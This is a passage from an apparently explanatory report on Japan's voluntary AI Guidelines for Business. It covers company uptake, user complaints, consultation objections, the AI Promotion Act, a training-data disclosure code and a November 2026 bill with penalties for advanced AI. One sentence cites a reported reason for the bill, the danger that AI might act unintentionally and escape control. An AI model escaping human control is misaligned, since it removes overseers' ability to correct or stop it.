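SoftBank is also pushing its staff to use AI as much as possible. Its management collects ideas for new AI businesses every month and rewards the people who submit them, so there are many ideas to check for risk. This account comes from a SoftBank employee who sits on the expert group that revises the Guidelines, so it is not a neutral view of their value.

LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo! JAPAN, aims to become Japan's most active user of generative AI, according to its *Responsible AI Initiatives*. In October 2023 it set up a department for AI ethics and governance, which makes internal rules, answers employees' questions and runs compulsory training for everyone. The department consults the Guidelines when it has to turn an abstract policy into a specific rule. LY Corporation told MIC's experts in October 2026 that no other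 Japanese guidance is comparable, because the Guidelines also cover business ethics. However, it set up the department six months before Version 1.0 was published, so the Guidelines helped a company that had already decided to govern its AI. The same may be true of many of the companies in the surveys.

The cloud industry association ASPIC has used the Guidelines to help other organisations choose software. Many companies have added generative AI to existing cloud services, and customers often cannot see which model a service runs on or whether the provider trains AI on what they type in. ASPIC (2026) counted more than 1,000 such services, in Japan and abroad, on offer or under consideration in 2025. It launched a certification scheme for these services on 30 June 2026.

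Providers apply separately for each service and disclose information about it, which ASPIC checks. ASPIC's *生成AI利用クラウドサービス（ASP・SaaS)の安全・信頼性に係る情報開示指針（第1.0版）* (2026) lists the items to disclose. It builds on MIC's existing disclosure guidance for cloud services and adds items on the risks and governance of generative AI. Some items are compulsory and others, such as the names of the main shareholders, are optional. For a third group, providers must disclose the information and should also consider a certain standard.

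The scheme is meant for customers without AI experts of their own. According to ASPIC's *生成AI利用クラウドサービス（ASP・SaaS）の安全・信頼性に係る情報開示認定 運用規程*, it is intended to help local governments, small companies and others compare services. ASPIC told MIC's experts that it had put government policy, centred on the Guidelines, into concrete form. It has already certified 336 services under an older cloud scheme that began in 2008. The new certificate shows that a provider has disclosed the required information and reached a certain level of service, but not that it follows the Guidelines as a whole.

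### Complaints and the ministries' response

Users have made much the same complaints since the first survey. The table lists these complaints alongside what the ministries have done or plan to do about them.

| Complaint | Response |
|---|---|
| The text is too long and hard to read | A draft user manual (March 2026); a shorter introduction planned for 2027 |
| It is too abstract to apply | More company cases and advice on contracts in Version 1.1; a separate casebook planned |
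| It has little for small firms | Advice in the manual to suit measures to the company's size; more small-company cases planned |
| Customers treat it as compulsory | A statement in the manual that it imposes no duty |
| Its fit with foreign rules is unclear | An update to Appendix 9, which matches it with overseas texts |
| Passages are hard to find | A chatbot; links and page references in the manual |

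Respondents also found the three roles confusing, which the ministries tried to fix in Version 1.2.

The draft manual is for companies that are just starting. MIC and METI recommend four preparations: find out where the organisation uses AI, set up a contact point for questions about risk, set up another for reporting incidents, and write rules that suit the AI in question. Companies can use existing teams for this and do not have to send every use of AI to the risk team. In the manual's example, high-risk uses need the team's approval and a department checks the rest itself. The manual also lists the pages of the Guidelines relevant to four common difficulties, such as contract templates that do not cover AI.

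This is much easier to follow than the appendix, but it still runs to 39 slides. One of MIC's advisers praised its clarity and asked for even simpler instructions for business users. Another reported that local government staff introducing AI wanted more detail, including system designs and security measures they could explain to their assemblies. The secretariat said it had argued at length over how much to include. A single document is unlikely to satisfy both groups. The second adviser later suggested publishing a short booklet alongside the full text.

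The Guidelines are long partly because advisers and companies ask for new risks, definitions and examples, and the ministries add them when they revise the text. For the 2027 version, the secretariat plans to cut the seven-page introduction and move the history of the Guidelines to the end. It would also move the 11 cases from the appendix to a separate casebook, which could grow without making the appendix longer. Most of the current cases come from IT companies and from developers or providers, so the secretariat wants more from other industries, business users, start-ups and small firms.

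More cases would only partly meet small firms' needs. In the 2024 survey and interviews, companies asked for a baseline for how much a small business must do. The manual's advice to do neither too much nor too little for the company's size doesn't set that baseline.

A software supplier complained that its customers had asked it to comply with the Guidelines to the letter. The ministries now list the belief that compliance is compulsory first among the misunderstandings that the manual corrects. The supplier can show this to its customers, but they can still make compliance a condition of the contract.

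One company said that its overseas colleagues and foreign regulators needed convincing that the Guidelines were adequate. They can use Appendix 9 to see where the Guidelines match foreign rules, but the foreign regulator decides whether a match is good enough.

The status of the chatbot is less clear. At the March 2026 meeting, the secretariat listed it among the improvements that came with Version 1.2, but the head of MIC's international strategy bureau described it as still under study. The secretariat now plans to mention the chatbot and the checklist in the introduction to the 2027 version, which should help readers like the respondent who could not find the checklist.

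Some companies had commercial objections to following the Guidelines. One provider feared that doing so would put it at a disadvantage, since the Guidelines are not legally binding and many competitors probably ignored them. Another respondent said that the extra cost in trial projects currently benefited neither the customer nor the supplier. In December 2025 the secretariat acknowledged that companies had too little incentive to use the Guidelines and suggested an award for best practice. An award might appeal to large companies that want publicity, but it would not cover the cost of the extra work in a small trial project.

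## Is a voluntary approach enough?

Japan still relies on voluntary rules for most uses of AI. For the most capable systems, the government has begun to doubt that they are enough, and on 27 November 2026 its AI strategy panel outlined a bill with penalties. The Guidelines would stay voluntary.

### The case for soft law

The ministries can revise the Guidelines without going to parliament, and they have done so three times since April 2024. Binding rules can take much longer to have any effect. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but in July 2026 postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *日本のAI法制* (2026), a newsletter by the law-firm network One Asia Lawyers.

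However, speed does not settle whether a voluntary approach is enough. Japan's parliament passed the country's AI law, the AI Promotion Act, only three months after the cabinet approved the bill. But the ministries have left many of their planned safeguards for AI agents until 2027.

The ministries also want companies to match their efforts to the risk. They defended this in their replies to a public consultation on the draft Guidelines, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (MIC and METI, 2024). One commenter objected that small firms lack the staff to guarantee that a system will work outside the conditions covered by its training data. The ministries answered that each company should act voluntarily, taking into account the system's purpose and the company's resources. When others asked when precautions become excessive, the ministries said this depends on the model and the service.

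Third, supporters in the consultation, including Google, SoftBank and Microsoft Japan, argued that binding rules could discourage companies from developing and using AI while the technology is changing so fast.

Hiroki Hibuka, a research professor at Kyoto University who helped draft Japan's first soft-law rules on AI, argued on a panel on 20 February 2026 that governments should adapt their existing laws before they write new AI statutes. He said every country already has binding laws on privacy, copyright and particular industries. He added that values such as fairness are hard to measure and that no country has benchmark standards for them. The panel is summarised in dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

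This is a defence of soft law alongside existing legislation, so it is weaker where no existing law covers the harm. Hibuka also doubted that executives would pay for independent checks without a clear economic benefit, and critics of voluntary rules make a similar argument.

### Objections in the 2024 consultation

The consultation ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and drew 3,947 opinions, 441 from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. Most of the organisations were companies or industry bodies. The ministries did not publish how many people took each side, and individuals wrote both for and against generative AI, so the total does not measure support for stricter law.

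The ministries separated calls for a law with penalties from comments on the draft itself. The distinction is useful because no rewording of the Guidelines would satisfy someone who wants Japan to ban unlicensed training on artists' work. That objection is to Japan's policy on AI and copyright, but the complaint that nobody outside a company checks its AI for bias is about the Guidelines themselves.

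| Objection | Who raised it | The ministries' reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs a law, with penalties for copyright infringement | Creators, among others | Noted; a footnote mentions separate work on copyright |
| Training on known pirate copies should be illegal | Publishers, creators and anti-piracy lawyers | Noted for future revisions |
| Outsiders should be able to verify companies' checks for bias | The law firm レゾネイト法律事務所 | An existing duty on providers covers this |
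| The Guidelines should cover people whom AI harms | Individuals, among others | They are for businesses, but they describe what businesses should do for such people |
| Japanese companies will feel obliged to comply and foreign ones will not | Industry groups, among others | Noted for future revisions |
| Outside audits are premature | Workday, Microsoft Japan and an internet industry group | Noted for future revisions |
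| The wording is too strong for soft law | Industry groups, among others | Softened a sentence about companies' duty to use AI |

レゾネイト法律事務所 objected that providers' internal checks for bias are insufficient. The law firm suggested that companies should have to report and publish the results of regular reviews, and that they should share cases of unexpected bias so that others could learn. The ministries did not answer this objection, because their reply only pointed to P-3 i, under which a provider evaluates its own system.

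In early 2024, Workday and other critics of outside audits reasonably objected that auditors had no agreed technical standards to apply and no professional standards of their own. They preferred companies to assess the impact of their systems themselves. That objection is weaker now because Japan gained its first accredited body for certifying AI management systems in January 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers. But the certificate covers a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still release a biased model.

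The Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of Japan's former outcaste communities, pointed out that some employers already used AI in hiring and asked what data about its community these systems had learned from. It wanted a way to demand disclosure and an explanation from the companies concerned, sanctions against people who use AI to incite discrimination, and better remedies for victims. The ministries noted these comments for future revisions. In Version 1.1 they did ask companies to respond to people harmed by an AI evaluation, but a rejected job applicant cannot use the Guidelines to force a company to reply.

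A national association of consumer advisers, 全国消費生活相談員協会, welcomed the Guidelines and doubted that restricting the use of AI would remove the risks. It thought restrictions might even create new risks through unexpected uses. But it was also very concerned that AI would spread while the existing risks went unaddressed.

Businesses succeeded in weakening some of the text. After comments from Google and two industry federations, the ministries limited business users' duties to inform the people concerned and to set up a contact point for enquiries to what is "reasonable". Individuals also won some changes. After one asked that companies disclose an AI system's dangers as well as its advantages, the ministries added risks to the information that companies should give.

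The commenters said that Japanese firms tend to treat guidelines as compulsory in practice, while foreign firms see no obligation at all. They offered no figures, so this complaint is harder to judge. If they are right, voluntary rules mainly burden companies that were already careful.

### How a voluntary text can bind

A company that ignores the Guidelines may still face consequences from customers, public buyers or courts.

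Contracts are the best-established route. If a customer writes the Guidelines into a contract, the supplier has a contractual duty to that customer to follow them. MIC's 2025 survey found that some companies already do this. But a vague principle makes a vague contract term. A promise to be "fair" is harder to enforce than a promise to keep logs for two years, which is easy to check. The contract also generally protects only the parties who signed it, so it would not help the job applicant.

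Government procurement could have a similar effect. Hibuka argued on the February panel that governments could create strong demand for independent checks by buying only verified AI. His argument is not evidence that Japanese public bodies make the Guidelines a condition of their contracts. There is a precedent in the United States, where some customers cite NIST's risk management framework, which is also voluntary, in their procurement requirements and contracts, according to One Asia Lawyers.

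The Guidelines' effect on negligence claims is mostly a matter of argument so far. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the other side could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. The Guidelines list known risks and precautions, so a claimant could use them to show what a careful company would have done. A company that followed the Guidelines could cite that in its defence.

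On 9 April 2026, METI published a manual on civil liability for AI, *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, which explains how existing law applies when AI causes damage to a third party. It distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that people rely on instead of their own judgment. A hiring tool would be the first kind if recruiters only consult it, and the second if the company lets it reject applicants by itself. One Asia Lawyers recommends reading the manual together with Version 1.2 when reviewing contracts or choosing contractors.

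Neither document binds a judge, and there are still very few precedents. However, one change from the consultation may affect which records claimants can use in court. The ministries now advise companies to consider how important their logs would be for proving liability when deciding how long to keep them.

### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles address national and local government, and none carries a penalty. One Asia Lawyers reads only Article 7 as setting rules of conduct for companies. They must try to make active use of AI to improve their business and create new industries, in line with the Act's basic principles, and they must cooperate with government measures. The duty to cooperate is worded more firmly than the duty to use AI, but there is no separate duty to make AI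 safe.

The government's main power over companies comes from Article 16, which requires it to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then take measures such as guidance and advice. Press reports suggest that the government might also name some of the companies involved. That could hurt a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not a little-known one.

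Article 13 requires the government to draw up a guideline that reflects international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, adopted it on 19 December 2025. The ten elements that it lists closely match the common guiding principles of the Guidelines. It then asks companies and research institutions to do five things in particular:

- run AI governance over a system's whole life, with management involved
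- be open, within reason, about training data and about the system's limits
- guard against criminal misuse and develop ways to identify AI-generated content
- prepare a plan for keeping the business running after a failure
- talk to the owners of data and, if the company's AI has great influence on society, look for ways to share profits with them

The Article 13 guideline is not binding either. One Asia Lawyers describes three layers, in which the Act sets the framework, the Article 13 guideline gives the general direction, and the Guidelines provide the practical detail. The Act therefore gives Japan's soft law a legal foundation without making the Guidelines compulsory.

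Japan and the EU differ clearly on AI-generated content. Under Japan's guidelines, companies should try to develop ways of identifying it and use them where necessary. Under the EU's AI Act, transparency about such content has been compulsory since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Japanese company that supplies generative AI to customers in the EU may have to follow the EU rules too.

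The parliamentary committees that examined the bill told the government to avoid overburdening companies, but to consider regulation in proportion to the risk if existing laws and guidelines could not deal with new dangers. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a new AI plan, in which it promised to review the Act continually.

### The training-data code of August 2026

In August 2026 the government took its next step on creators' complaints by adopting another voluntary document, the "Principles Code" for generative AI providers. Under the code, providers should disclose what data they trained their models on and how they obtained it. The code also covers foreign companies that offer services in Japan (Amber V, 2026, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data to*, on the games site Automaton).

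The code works on a "comply or explain" basis. The government publishes a list of the companies that comply, with links to their disclosures, and asks the others why they do not. It planned to start accepting responses around autumn 2026. The Guidelines have no such mechanism, so a company can ignore them without anyone outside noticing.

The code is also more specific than the Guidelines. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that, under the draft, companies should avoid pirate sites and publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data online. A manga artist who finds AI-generated images online that resemble their own work, and begins to prepare a lawsuit, could ask the provider whether the work was in the training data. The provider should answer if the request meets certain conditions, but the government will not force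 it to reveal trade secrets or security information.

The publishers and lawyers who wrote to the ministries in 2024 wanted the law to treat training on material from pirate manga sites as infringement. They cited an estimate that such sites had caused about 382 billion yen of damage in 2023. Two and a half years later, companies are only asked to avoid those sites.

According to Amber V, many Japanese internet users welcomed any effort to protect intellectual property, but some doubted that large foreign AI companies would comply with the code without legal pressure. The list will test that doubt, because anyone will be able to see which of those companies are missing from it. It will not show whether the disclosures are accurate, and an artist who receives no answer will still have to go to court.

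### The bill of November 2026

The government is moving towards binding rules for the most powerful AI. 日本時事新聞 reported that a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft on 11 November 2026. Companies whose AI exceeds a certain capability level would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties.

A fuller outline followed on 18 November. It covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it applies to foreign companies too, and penalises only those that fail to report or disobey an order. The government would therefore have to find a weakness in a company's safeguards and order the company to correct it before the company could be penalised for that weakness.

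The strategy panel presented the outline of the bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo report republished by the Chinese site Sina adds a duty to report serious incidents. It gives another reason for the bill, the danger that AI might act in unintended ways and escape control.

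The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals, along with on-site inspections, but Jiji's report has no figures. A fine of that size would mean little to the largest AI companies, so the government's power to inspect them and issue orders would probably matter more.

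At the end of November, the government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament. It said it wanted to finish the text early, but the details can still change. The most important detail is the capability threshold, which will determine how many companies have to comply.

The bill would turn part of the Guidelines' advice for advanced AI into law. The Hiroshima code of conduct already covers weapons and cyber risks and information about incidents, and the bill would give companies above the threshold legal duties on much the same subjects. These companies would include developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports call them "providers", a term with a narrower meaning in the Guidelines.

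Most of what the Guidelines cover would remain voluntary, apart from what existing laws require. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would have no new duty to check it for bias or explain a rejection. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds would not have to limit the agent's access or prepare a way to switch the agent off, although the ministries plan to recommend both in March 2027. If the agent runs on a model above the threshold, the new duties would presumably fall on the company that supplies the model, and the shop would still decide how closely to supervise the agent.
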